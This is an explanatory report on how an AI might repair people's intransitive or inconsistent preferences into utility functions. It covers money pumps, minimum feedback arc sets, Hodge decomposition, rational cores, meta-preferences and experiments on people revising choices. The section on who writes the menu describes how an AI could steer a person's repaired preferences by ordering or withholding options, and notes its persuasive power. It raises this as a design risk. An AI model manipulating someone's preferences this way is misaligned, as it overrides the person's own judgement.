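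These tests also matter for predicted choices, because a model of Mara may be more or less consistent than Mara. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's measure, higher than people in similar experiments, though the experiment used only two goods and few budgets. In a study by Wen, models became substantially less consistent when told to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert, for example. So some contradictions in a simulated Mara's choices might come from the simulation.

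### How common cycles are

The best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles.

| Prize | Chance of winning | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Each participant chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. When two gambles were neighbours in the table, where the chances of winning differ by only 1/24, a sizeable group tended to choose the one with the larger prize. Between the top and bottom gambles, however, they tended to choose the one with the better chance, so their preferences formed a cycle.

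Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this rule can produce a cycle from transitive preferences. They imagine a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking changes from day to day while remaining transitive on each.

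The researchers therefore looked for choices that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. Suppose someone prefers *x* to *y* 90% of the time and *y* to *z* 90% of the time. Both must hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold, a transitive person prefers *x* to *z*. In general,

*P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) − *P*(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

This is the *triangle inequality*. Jim's adviser satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. In the 90% example, an adviser who chose *x* over *z* only 70% of the time would violate it. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed many sets of human and animal choices and found violations no more often than their test's false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. They concluded that people's preferences are generally transitive.

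The test cannot rule out all cycles, because someone who followed a cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would choose each option equally often and pass. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts a different method with that of Regenwetter and colleagues, which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for every choice. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals predictably violated Tversky's majority criterion. This is compatible with what Regenwetter and colleagues found, because Jim's adviser violates that criterion too.

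Lasting cycles therefore seem rarer than Tversky's experiment suggests, at least for simple gambles. The AI could avoid creating false cycles by recording the circumstances of each predicted choice. But it would have to rank many options. A thousand options contain about 166 million groups of three, so even if only one group in a million formed a cycle, there would be about 166 cycles to repair.

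### Money pumps

Cyclic preferences are usually called irrational because a trader can exploit them. Suppose Mara has a place on the hike. She prefers the film to the hike and the museum to the film, so she accepts when the trader offers to swap the hike for the film, and then the film for the museum. Finally, he offers her the hike back in exchange for the museum and £1. If she prefers the hike to the museum by more than £1, she accepts. She is then back where she began but £1 poorer, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

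The main reply is that if Mara knows about all three offers, she should predict that taking the museum will lead her to pay £1 for the hike. Her real choice at the second offer is therefore between the film and a hike that costs her £1. She prefers the film, so she keeps it and pays nothing.

Gustafsson accepts this reply but changes the order of the offers. The trader tells Mara that she can pay £1 at once to keep her place on the hike. If she refuses, he will offer her the museum in exchange for the hike, and if she refuses that too, the film. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. Mara reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the film. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the museum and the film, and would take the museum. So her choice now is between the museum and the hike minus £1, and she pays the £1. She could have kept the hike for free by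 refusing every offer, but she knows that she would not refuse them all.

A *resolute* person would decide to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson argues that this defence fails once it is spelled out. He also thinks it doesn't matter that Mara will probably never meet such a trader, because rationality should not depend on luck. But he says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm, so an AI meant to help Mara needs another reason to change them. It has one, because it cannot pick her best option while every option is worse than some other. But the argument does not show which of her three preferences to give up.

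### Deleting the fewest comparisons

A natural rule is to change as little as possible. niplav, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, represents preferences as a diagram with an arrow from each option to every option that the person likes less, so a cycle is a loop of arrows. A smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop is called a *minimum feedback arc set*. For Mara's three options, removing any one arrow breaks the loop, so there are three equally good repairs.

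| Comparison deleted | Repaired order |
|---|---|
| Film over hike | Hike, museum, film |
| Hike over museum | Museum, film, hike |
| Museum over film | Film, hike, museum |

The rule preserves as many of Mara's preferences as it can and still leaves her favourite completely open.

A stepwise method of repairing Mara's diagram first deletes a minimum feedback arc set, then adds the missing comparisons in every way that creates no new loop. A direct method compares the diagram with every complete order and keeps the orders that need the fewest additions and deletions in total. niplav proves that both methods always give the same results. Every complete order of the same options contains the same number of comparisons, so each extra deletion requires an extra addition. The orders that need the fewest changes in total therefore also need the fewest deletions.

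Finding even one of these orders is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large set of options. There may also be many of them. niplav examined every diagram with up to five options, including those with gaps. The counts imply that the repair is unique for 28% of diagrams with three options, 16% with four and 10% with five. An earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, gives an example with seven options, seven comparisons and only one loop that has 49 equally good repairs.

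A worse fault of counting comparisons is that the ranking can depend on how many similar options are on the list, as one of niplav's examples shows. Suppose there are two museums in town, and Mara feels about each as she did about the one. She prefers the hike to both museums, both museums to the film, and the film to the hike. These preferences form two loops, both containing the preference for the film over the hike. Deleting that preference breaks both loops, whereas any other repair needs at least two deletions, so the rule puts the hike first and the film last. With one museum and two films, it would instead delete the preference for the hike over the museum and put the museum first. The AI would then take Mara to the museum instead of hiking, although her feelings about hikes, museums and films have not changed.

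One might try to preserve every part of a person's preferences that is already consistent, by requiring each part to survive in at least one of the repaired orders. niplav proves that this can require exponentially many orders. The example has *n* three-way cycles, with everything in one cycle better than everything in the next. A largest consistent part contains one comparison from each cycle, so there are 3ⁿ of them. A single order can contain at most 2ⁿ of these parts, because it can keep only two of the three comparisons in each cycle. Covering them all therefore takes at least 1.5ⁿ orders, which is more than 600 million for 50 cycles.

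### Using the strength of preferences

When three preferences form a cycle, their directions alone give no reason to delete one instead of another, but their strengths might. Suppose Mara prefers A to B by 3 units, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. The simplest rule drops the weakest preference, C over A, and gives the order A, B, C.

*Hodge decomposition* divides the strengths into a part that fits a consistent set of scores and a circular part. If each strength were the difference between two options' scores, the strengths would add up to zero around the loop. Here they add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the method subtracts a circular part of 2 from each comparison.

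| Comparison | Strength | Circular part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over A | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The remainder in the last row means that A is better than C by 1. A is therefore one unit above B and C, which tie.

These scores fit the original strengths best by least squares. They differ from each strength by 2, so the squared errors add up to 12. If we drop C over A and keep the other two strengths, A must be better than C by 5, whereas Mara preferred C by 1, an error of 6, or 36 when squared. But the Hodge method changes all three of her comparisons and removes her preference for B over C entirely. It makes most sense if all her judgements are slightly wrong. If she made only one mistake, deleting a comparison is more faithful to her.

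The Hodge method is also much faster, with a running time that grows with the cube of the number of options. It gives a single set of scores if we accept ties. But it does not solve the problem of the two museums. If every preference has a strength of 1, the hike, the museum and the film tie when there is only one museum. Adding a second museum puts the hike half a unit above the film.

Someone also has to measure how strong each preference is. In *Preference Regression*, Caradonna (2023) proposes asking how much of something, such as money, one would have to add to the worse option to make it as good as the better one. Mara, for example, might find B plus £3 as good as A. He shows that any set of such measurements splits in exactly one way into a consistent part and a sum of cycles. The best consistent preference is then the solution to a least-squares problem, to which one can add conditions,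 such as that more money is always better.

This only works smoothly for a model of preferences in which adding the same amount of something to two options never changes which is better. Many models satisfy this condition for a suitable choice of what to add. The choice doesn't affect the final order for a consistent person, but it may matter a lot for someone like Mara, who might feel strongly about one comparison when she has to pay money and about another when she has to give up free time.

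### Repairing preferences between lotteries

Repair is harder for lotteries, because even two outcomes give infinitely many of them. niplav tried two ways of representing inconsistent preferences between lotteries. One is the diagram of outcomes with strengths, which can be used to calculate how good each lottery is but cannot represent every contradiction. Suppose each lottery gives Mara some chance of the hike, and the film otherwise. She prefers a 75% chance of the hike to a 25% chance, but a 30% chance to a 70% chance. The first preference implies that the hike is better than the film and the second that it is worse, and a single strength cannot represent both.

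The other way is to list which lotteries she prefers to which. Such a list can represent any contradiction, but it may be infinite and impossible to summarise, and niplav found no method for repairing it. niplav considers neither representation satisfactory.

The Allais choices show that computing power is not the only difficulty. They involve just two comparisons, R1 over R2 and R3 over R4, and giving up either one removes the contradiction. Minimal editing therefore allows two opposite repairs. One implies that a certain million is better than a 10 in 11 chance of five million, and the other implies that it is worse.

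Caradonna's method offers a partial solution. To measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another, it mixes the worse lottery with a certainty of the best prize until the person finds the mixture as good as the better lottery. If that takes a half-and-half mixture, the strength is ln 2, or about 0.69. The AI could then choose the expected-utility preference closest to all the measured strengths. This needs only finitely many measurements, so it avoids niplav's infinite list. But it still defines closeness by least squares, and Mara may not agree with that definition.

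### Keeping only the comparisons that survive

All these methods require a complete order. Several economists instead discard every doubtful comparison and accept an incomplete order. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), for example, counts A as better than B if the person never chooses B when A is available. This rule also covers choices that depend on wording, so it leaves the two disease programmes unranked for people who switch between them when the description changes.

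Suppose Mara would pick the museum if offered all three Saturday plans. She never picks the film when the museum is available, or the hike when the film is available, so the rule ranks the museum above the film and the film above the hike. It does not rank the museum above the hike, because she picks the hike when offered only those two. They concede in their paper's abstract that their criterion is "not universally discerning".

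In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) starts from comparisons between pairs of options. He lists some sensible properties for a method of inferring a person's true preferences from intransitive comparisons, and proves that only one method has them all. For preferences that cover every pair of options, this method keeps a comparison of A over B only if every option at least as good as A is also at least as good as B, and A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as. Mara's preference for the hike over the museum fails this test because she prefers the film to the hike but not to the museum. Her other two preferences fail in the same way. If she would rather do any of the three than stay at home, those three comparisons survive. Adding a second museum doesn't change these results.

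*The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) extends the idea to independence. The *rational core* is the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies transitivity, independence and a condition linking it to the rest of their preferences. Under this condition, if the core ranks A above B and the person finds B at least as good as C, they must also find A at least as good as C. The same holds when the core comparison comes second. Without this condition, there might be no largest part. One can find the core by applying Nishimura's test and then removing every comparison that fails independence for some mixture, but the order of these steps matters.

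Under fairly mild conditions, a set of utility functions describes the core, which ranks one lottery above another when all the functions agree. The core therefore contains neither of the Allais choices. If it ranked R1 above R2, every function in the set would satisfy the corresponding inequality from the proof above, so the core would also have to rank R4 above R3, but the person prefers R3.

The paper compares the core to the Pareto criterion, which also makes only the judgements on which everyone agrees. Such an incomplete ranking can still be useful for a group. *Empirical welfare economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) asks when a division of goods between people could be Pareto-optimal, given only their past choices. It shows that a division is Pareto-optimal for some set of utility functions consistent with those choices exactly when it is efficient for an incomplete ranking derived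 from the choices and from convexity, the assumption that people like mixtures of goods. This result can rule out wasteful divisions without a complete utility function for anyone.

The gaps are more of a problem for Armstrong, whose sum needs a number for every option. *Choice and individual welfare* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2008) examines what is needed to derive a complete ranking from inconsistent choices. Suppose a friend picks *x* when offered *x* or *y*, but picks *y* when offered *x*, *y* or *z*, and you want to give her one of them as a present. You might favour *x* because she chose it in the direct comparison, or *y* because she chose it over more alternatives.

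Chambers and Hayashi's main requirement is that if two sets of choices each support *x* over *y*, the combined set should too. Together with some further conditions, this means an option's score must be a weighted sum of how often the person chooses it in each situation. If the choice between two options has weight 3 and the choice among three has weight 2, *x* scores 3 and *y* scores 2, so *x* is the better present. If we swap the weights, *y* is better. The weights have to come from a prior view about which choices matter most, and Chambers and Hayashi describe any ranking of *x* and *y* as an outside value judgement. Armstrong's model leaves that judgement to the person making the choices.

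## Repair by stated meta-preferences

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. He thought that this capacity to favour some of one's own desires over others distinguishes persons from other creatures. In 1974 the philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey restated the idea in terms of preferences, with a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen proposed that people can also rank whole rankings of outcomes. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, quotes Sen's description of these higher rankings as "reflecting what [an individual] would like his preference to be".

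Silva-Leander distinguishes a person's self-centred ranking from a reasoned one they share with other members of a group. If either ranking can lead to a choice, the choice does not show which one did. Someone who takes the bus to work may enjoy the ride, or may hate it but think everybody ought to leave the car at home. An AI therefore cannot infer Mara's meta-preferences from her behaviour alone, and for this step Armstrong switched from what people would choose to what they would say.

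### How the procedure works

When a person's predicted choices violate transitivity or independence, the AI predicts how the person would resolve the conflict. If the person would see no need to resolve it, the AI predicts which consistent set of preferences they would pick from a menu. It could generate the menu with one of the algorithms already described.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how the statistician Leonard Savage once repaired his own preferences this way. Savage considered the Allais choices with prizes half the size of those given earlier and, like most people, picked R1 and R3. This embarrassed him, because his own theory of rational choice required independence. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide the prize.

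| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| R2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| R3 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |
| R4 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 make up the 89% part of the lotteries, which should not affect either choice under independence. Savage therefore asked himself only whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, and found that he would not. He kept R1, switched from R3 to R4, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

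Savage firmly wanted his preferences to satisfy independence, and he found a question whose answer he trusted more than his first two choices. Armstrong's menu is for people who have never heard of independence and would not think to imagine the tickets.

### Why meta-preferences enter only here

One reader of *CEV-inspired models* found it odd that Armstrong used meta-preferences only at this step. The reader expected any such theory to give extra weight from the start to the preferences a person approves of.

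If Jeffrey's smoker would take the cigarette every time, his choices may be consistent. The AI then finds nothing to repair and never asks him what he thinks of his smoking. The model would also keep the murder that Yudkowsky would leave out of Fred's volition, so long as Fred would choose it consistently. Philosophers introduced meta-preferences to describe cases like these, but Armstrong's procedure does not address them.

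The same reader also saw a danger in the other direction, since the self that people approve of is often a distant ideal, and they might not want to live as that person. Somebody who approves of running at five every morning may be miserable if an AI arranges their life around it. Another reader suggested simulating each person until further reflection would no longer change their views, a state called reflective equilibrium, and then asking which preferences they endorse. The reply was that this could be done, but that such an equilibrium is harder to define and to model. Armstrong's narrow use of meta-preferences at least means that the AI overrules Mara only where her choices already conflict.

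### Who writes the menu

Mara's cycle has three equally good repairs, and an AI that wants to discard as little as possible would offer her all three.

Each order on this menu ranks a different option first, and the order Mara picks can change the plan for both her and Joel. Suppose her middle option always scores 0.6, and Joel's scores are still 0 for the hike, 0.8 for the museum and 1 for the film. The totals are then as follows.

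| Order Mara picks | Hike | Museum | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, museum, film | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Museum, film, hike | 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Film, hike, museum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |

The museum wins in the first two rows and the film in the last. If Mara has a clear view about which comparison to give up, as she did in the original example, there is no problem. If she has none and tends to take whatever is at the top of the list, whoever arranges the list decides where she and Joel go.

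Showing her two orders at a time gives the AI even more control. Suppose Mara judges an order by the option it ranks first. She then prefers the hike-first order to the museum-first one, museum-first to film-first, and film-first to hike-first, which is her original cycle. The AI can therefore make any of the three win by holding it back until the end. If it first shows her hike-first and museum-first, she picks hike-first, then prefers film-first to it. If it starts with museum-first and film-first, she picks museum-first, then prefers hike-first to it.

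Longer menus create another problem, because somebody has to shorten them. niplav's example with seven options had 49 equally good repairs, more than most people would read carefully. Shuffling the list would stop the AI from favouring an option, but the result might then depend on chance. As with the different phrasings of a question, the AI could instead work out Mara's answer for every arrangement of the menu, and treat a preference order as hers only if she would pick it in nearly all of them.

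### What people do when they see the conflict

In several experiments, researchers have shown people that their choices break a rule and let them respond. In a 1969 study of gambles, Tversky found that students who had made intransitive choices endorsed transitivity once he pointed out the intransitivity. A year earlier, MacCrimmon had discussed the principles of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour each. Most of their choices satisfied the principles at first or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he might have talked them into accepting the principles.

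Paul Slovic and Tversky tried to be more neutral in 1974. They gave people the Allais choices, a similar puzzle about bets with unknown odds, and written arguments for and against independence. Few people changed their choices after reading why those choices violated independence. In a second experiment, people read the arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against independence more convincing in both problems, yet most chose as independence requires in the Allais problem. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes this second experiment as puzzling.

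In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested which rules people accept for their own choices. They recruited 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, and presented each rule as an algorithm that could choose lotteries for them. Under the transitivity rule, for instance, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Participants could accept the algorithm or make the last choice themselves, and either decision could determine their pay.

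Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Whenever someone broke a rule they had accepted, a screen showed the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

The study covered four rules besides transitivity and independence. *Dominance* requires choosing a lottery if, for every prize level, it gives a better chance of winning at least that much. *Branch independence* requires that if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in the same way in both should not change the choice. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. *Repetition*, as this report calls it, requires people to choose the same way when they face the same choice again.

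| Rule | Accepted it | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Repetition | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

The last three columns are shares of the 468 conflicts between an accepted rule and a person's choices. People changed their choices in 47% of these conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. The remaining few per cent were mixed responses. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who did not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

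The transitivity figures are encouraging for Armstrong, though they rest on only 41 conflicts. The figures for independence are much worse. Nielsen and Rehbeck cannot tell whether people care less about the rules that involve mixing lotteries or just find them harder to understand. Tiredness may also explain why people left some conflicts unresolved. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

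The researchers included the opposite of each rule to check whether people obey any rule an experimenter offers. One such opposite gives C to someone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants accepted these opposite rules only 11% of the time. When their choices conflicted with one they had accepted, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%.

A second study, with 500 people online, tested only independence but used a procedure closer to Armstrong's menu. Participants who wanted to follow the rule after breaking it saw the sets of choices that the rule allows and picked one. Participants changed their choices to satisfy independence in 31% of conflicts with it, and changed them to satisfy the opposite rule in 31% of conflicts with that rule. So a menu can produce consistent answers from people who don't particularly favour the principle behind it.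 People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students about hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 returned two to four weeks later for a second session. The researchers split the independence axiom into six simpler principles. Under each principle, a student should give the same answer to two presentations of a choice. When a student's answers differed, the researchers asked the student whether the two situations were different enough to justify it. When a student's choices formed a cycle, they invited the student to rank the options or tick a box to decline.

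Among the students who came to both sessions, the share of possible cycles that occurred fell from 38.1% at the start to 5.3% at the end. The students ranked the options in about 73% of the cycles they were shown and made their answers agree in 46% of the other conflicts. The researchers also asked them to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. They changed only 1.9% of these, so the question alone did not make them revise. Reconsideration did not reduce violations of the principle that a choice later in life should not depend on whether one turned down a safe investment earlier. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at first and 14.2% at the end.

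Both studies gave people some instruction before asking for their verdict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the methods in this field as "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'". If an AI explains transitivity to Mara, the explanation may likewise sway her verdict, and the AI will probably be more persuasive than an economist.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Mara looks at her cycle and says she is happy with it. Benjamin and colleagues told their students about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling this way. Sometimes a fuller description removes the cycle. If Mara likes a hike after a week of museums, a museum after a film and a film after a hike, she wants variety, and the AI only has to record what she did last time. But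 if she means the cycle literally, no utility function can represent it. The AI could insist that she use the menu, treat the three options as equally good, or leave her out of the sum, but each of these replaces her view with something she has rejected. This is an instance of refusal to choose, which Armstrong listed as one of the difficulties he set aside.

Mara's meta-preferences may also conflict. She may want her choices to be transitive and also want to keep all three of her comparisons, because each seems right when she considers it alone. Many participants who left a conflict unresolved in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment may have felt this way. The researchers cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that such conflicts are natural, and that a person may follow the rule in one case and their judgement in another without giving up either. When her meta-preferences conflict,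 asking Mara what she would say yields two answers, and Armstrong's model has no rule for weighing them.

The order of the questions can matter even if Mara answers each one sincerely. If the AI first asks about the film and the hike, she may remember that she was tired and drop her preference for the film. If it first asks about the hike and the museum, she may realise that she was imagining perfect weather and drop her preference for the hike. Either answer breaks the cycle, so the AI never asks the other question. Armstrong's later limit on hypothetical questions, which admits only a brief first intervention, does not help, because both questions are brief and either could come first. The AI could detect the problem by predicting her answers for every order, but it would still need a way to combine those answers.

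Finally, Mara may give up her wish for consistency once she sees what it requires. She might accept independence in the abstract, but reject it when she learns that she would have to change one of her Allais choices. Laboratory participants did this in 16% of their conflicts with that rule, and online participants in 24%. Armstrong's menu contains only consistent sets, so she cannot choose this. Adding "none of these" would be easy, and Benjamin and colleagues offered something similar for cycles. But if the AI accepts that answer, it cannot give her the kind of utility function that the rest of the model needs.

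### Preferences about meta-preferences

When a person's meta-preferences conflict, an AI can ask which of them the person would prefer to act on. The answer may conflict with other preferences at the same level, which would require a further question at a higher level, and so on without end. Frankfurt thought a person could end this regress by identifying decisively with one desire. Mara might do that, but an AI cannot assume she will.

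A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed making the series part of the method. One would start with a rough version of CEV and ask it about the next version, such as how to treat intransitive preferences, how to combine people's wishes and whether to consider animals. The answers would define the next version, which would be asked the same questions. The commenter recognised that this process might settle on a stable answer, cycle between several, or drift to something nobody would call reasonable. There might also be more than one stable answer, in which case the result would depend on the starting point.

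The last of these can easily happen. Suppose Mara's preferences conflict because she judges differently when rested than when tired, and the AI has to decide which self to consult. If each self says to trust itself, the AI will keep consulting whichever one it starts with. If each recommends the other instead, the AI will alternate between them forever.

The commenter suggested checking each version for basic sanity, but admitted that such checks might just reflect our own biases. Someone else pointed out that once a version becomes a utility function, later versions will usually keep the same one. This is expected, because an agent that maximises a utility function will usually want its successor to do the same.

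### How much consistency to want

Armstrong's 2011 model requires consistency, and people state only how they would like to achieve it. He later saw the wish for consistency as one meta-preference among others. For example, his favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods and would like to lose some very bad ones, but he does not want to lose mood changes altogether. A repair that gave him a single favourite film would remove variation he wants to keep.

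He illustrated the choice with a desire for a certain amount of company each week. We could call this an inconsistency, on the grounds that a person either likes company or doesn't, and replace it with one or the other. We could accept it as a real preference for an average amount. Or we could say that the person really wants to feel connected, and that company is only a means to that. All three treatments can give consistent preferences, so we cannot use consistency to decide which is right.

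Each of them also goes wrong if overused. If we treat every awkward desire as an error, few desires will be left. If we accept them all, the AI has to promote every passing mood and bias. If we explain them all as means to a few simple feelings, the AI may produce those feelings directly, with drugs for example, and do away with the friends. Armstrong concluded that we need people's meta-preferences to decide what counts as inconsistent. Meta-preferences play a larger part in his 2019 research agenda.

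### Discovering or constructing preferences

Savage's talk of correcting an error suggests that he had a consistent preference all along and only had to find it. Infante and colleagues think behavioural economists too often assume this when they look for people's "true" preferences. In effect, these economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They use psychology to explain the shell's mistakes, but nobody explains how the agent inside came to have complete and consistent preferences.

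Their main example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings and unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. If he were required to have a fixed preference anyway, he would have to invent one, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

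They make a similar point about Savage. His question about the $500,000 added a third preference to two that already conflicted, and he used it to settle the conflict because he felt surest of it. This was reasonable, but other reflections might have led him to a different answer. Savage himself remarked that in such cases "deduction will typically be of little relevance".

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, give a more formal reason for doubt. They build on John Broome's account of reasoning as a process in which some of our attitudes lead us to form new ones. From three theorems, they argue that such reasoning can add attitudes that follow from those we have, but cannot make our attitudes consistent or complete. Mara prefers the hike to the museum and the museum to the film, so she can reason her way to preferring the hike to the film.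 But she already prefers the film to the hike, so she now has two opposite preferences. More reasoning of this kind will not remove either, so she has to decide which one to give up.

Infante and colleagues do not object to repair itself. They compare it to the work of a statistician whose model of unemployment gives every job seeker one home. Some people have two homes and others have none, so the statistician has to classify them somewhat arbitrarily, but nobody would claim that this reveals where they truly live. Similarly, a doctor who has to decide how to treat an unconscious patient might turn the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey into consistent preferences, without needing to claim that the patient had those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues quote, defends the economists on related grounds. He argues that one can usefully attribute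 consistent preferences to a person without supposing that they exist, as an account of what matters most to the person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute".

Armstrong's procedure is compatible with all this, since the AI predicts what Joe would say and never has to consult a SuperReasoner. But if repair constructs preferences, accuracy alone cannot justify choosing one menu over another. The choice needs other grounds, such as that the menu treats the options fairly or that people would still stand by their answers later.

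The Cornell students' answers suggest that repair partly corrects mistakes and partly changes what people want. In 46% of their explanations for changing a choice, they said they had made a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Their choices also became somewhat more stable, with 68% the same in both sessions before reconsideration and 72% afterwards. Even among students who faced the same sums of money both times, about 22% of final choices differed between sessions, so the preferences an AI constructed for them would depend partly on the day they were asked.

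## From repaired preferences to a utility function

Whichever repair a person accepts, the AI then has consistent preferences but no numerical utilities, which Armstrong adds in his last step. Transitivity and independence, the two conditions he repairs, are not enough to derive these utilities.

### The representation theorem

The usual way to turn preferences into numbers is to apply a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s for their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The first edition discussed the subject mainly in words. They explain in the preface to the second edition that they had promised to publish the proof in a journal but found it more convenient to add it as an appendix.

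The theorem applies to someone who compares lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four conditions. Completeness and transitivity let the person rank all the lotteries, with ties allowed. Independence must hold in both directions, so a comparison stays the same when the same third lottery is mixed into both options or removed from both. The new condition is *continuity*. If C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then for some probability *p*, B is exactly as good as a lottery that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise.

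A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks every pair of lotteries as the person does. Any other function that does this has the form *a* × *u* + *b*, where *a* is positive, so only the unit and the zero point still have to be chosen.

Completeness and transitivity alone would give an order, and averages of numbers that only record an order are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two coin tosses. One has outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and the other has outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, above the first's.

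Armstrong's repair does not ensure continuity, which would rule out infinite differences in value, or completeness, which would rule out refusals to choose. He set both of these cases aside.

### Reading the numbers off gambles

Suppose an AI can follow one of four policies, P, Q, R and S, and has to find Ben's utility for each. He likes Q best, then R, then P, then S. To fix the scale, the AI gives Q a utility of 10 and S a utility of 0.

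To find Ben's utility for R, it works out whether he would rather have R or let a wheel decide between Q and S. If the wheel gave Q a 50% chance, he would take R. At 95% he would take the wheel, and at 90% he would not mind either way. His utility for R is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. He finds P as good as a 30% chance of Q and a 70% chance of S, so his utility for P is 3.

Ana likes P best and finds R and S equally bad. She is indifferent between Q and a gamble with a 20% chance of P and an 80% chance of S.

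| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

These are expected utilities.

The AI can now calculate how Ben would judge gambles it has not considered. Suppose a coin toss decides between P and R. By independence, he is indifferent if we replace P with the 30% chance of Q that he finds equally good, and R with the 90% chance. The coin toss then gives a 60% chance of Q, so its utility is 6, the average of 3 and 9. The proof of the theorem likewise converts every lottery into a chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, and ranks the lotteries by that chance.

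Further questions can test the numbers. Ben should find P as good as a gamble that gives a one in three chance of R and S otherwise, because a third of 9 is 3. If he would need an even chance of R to find the gamble as good as P, the repair has missed something, and his utility for P would depend on which gamble the AI used.

The gap between P and R is six times the gap between R and Q, whatever the scale. But nothing so far makes Ben's 10 for Q comparable with Ana's 10 for P.

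### When one good always comes first

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes someone who values friends and money but values one more friend above any amount of money. Suppose this person, Clara, judges gambles the same way, by the expected number of friends first and by expected money only to break ties.

To find Clara's utility for £100, the AI looks for a chance of a new friend that she values equally, but no such chance exists. She would give up the £100 for any chance above zero, even one in a billion, but not for nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and a friend has a utility of 1, the utility of £100 must be greater than 0 but smaller than every positive fraction, and no real number is. Clara's preferences violate continuity but are complete, transitive and independent, so Armstrong's procedure would find nothing to repair.

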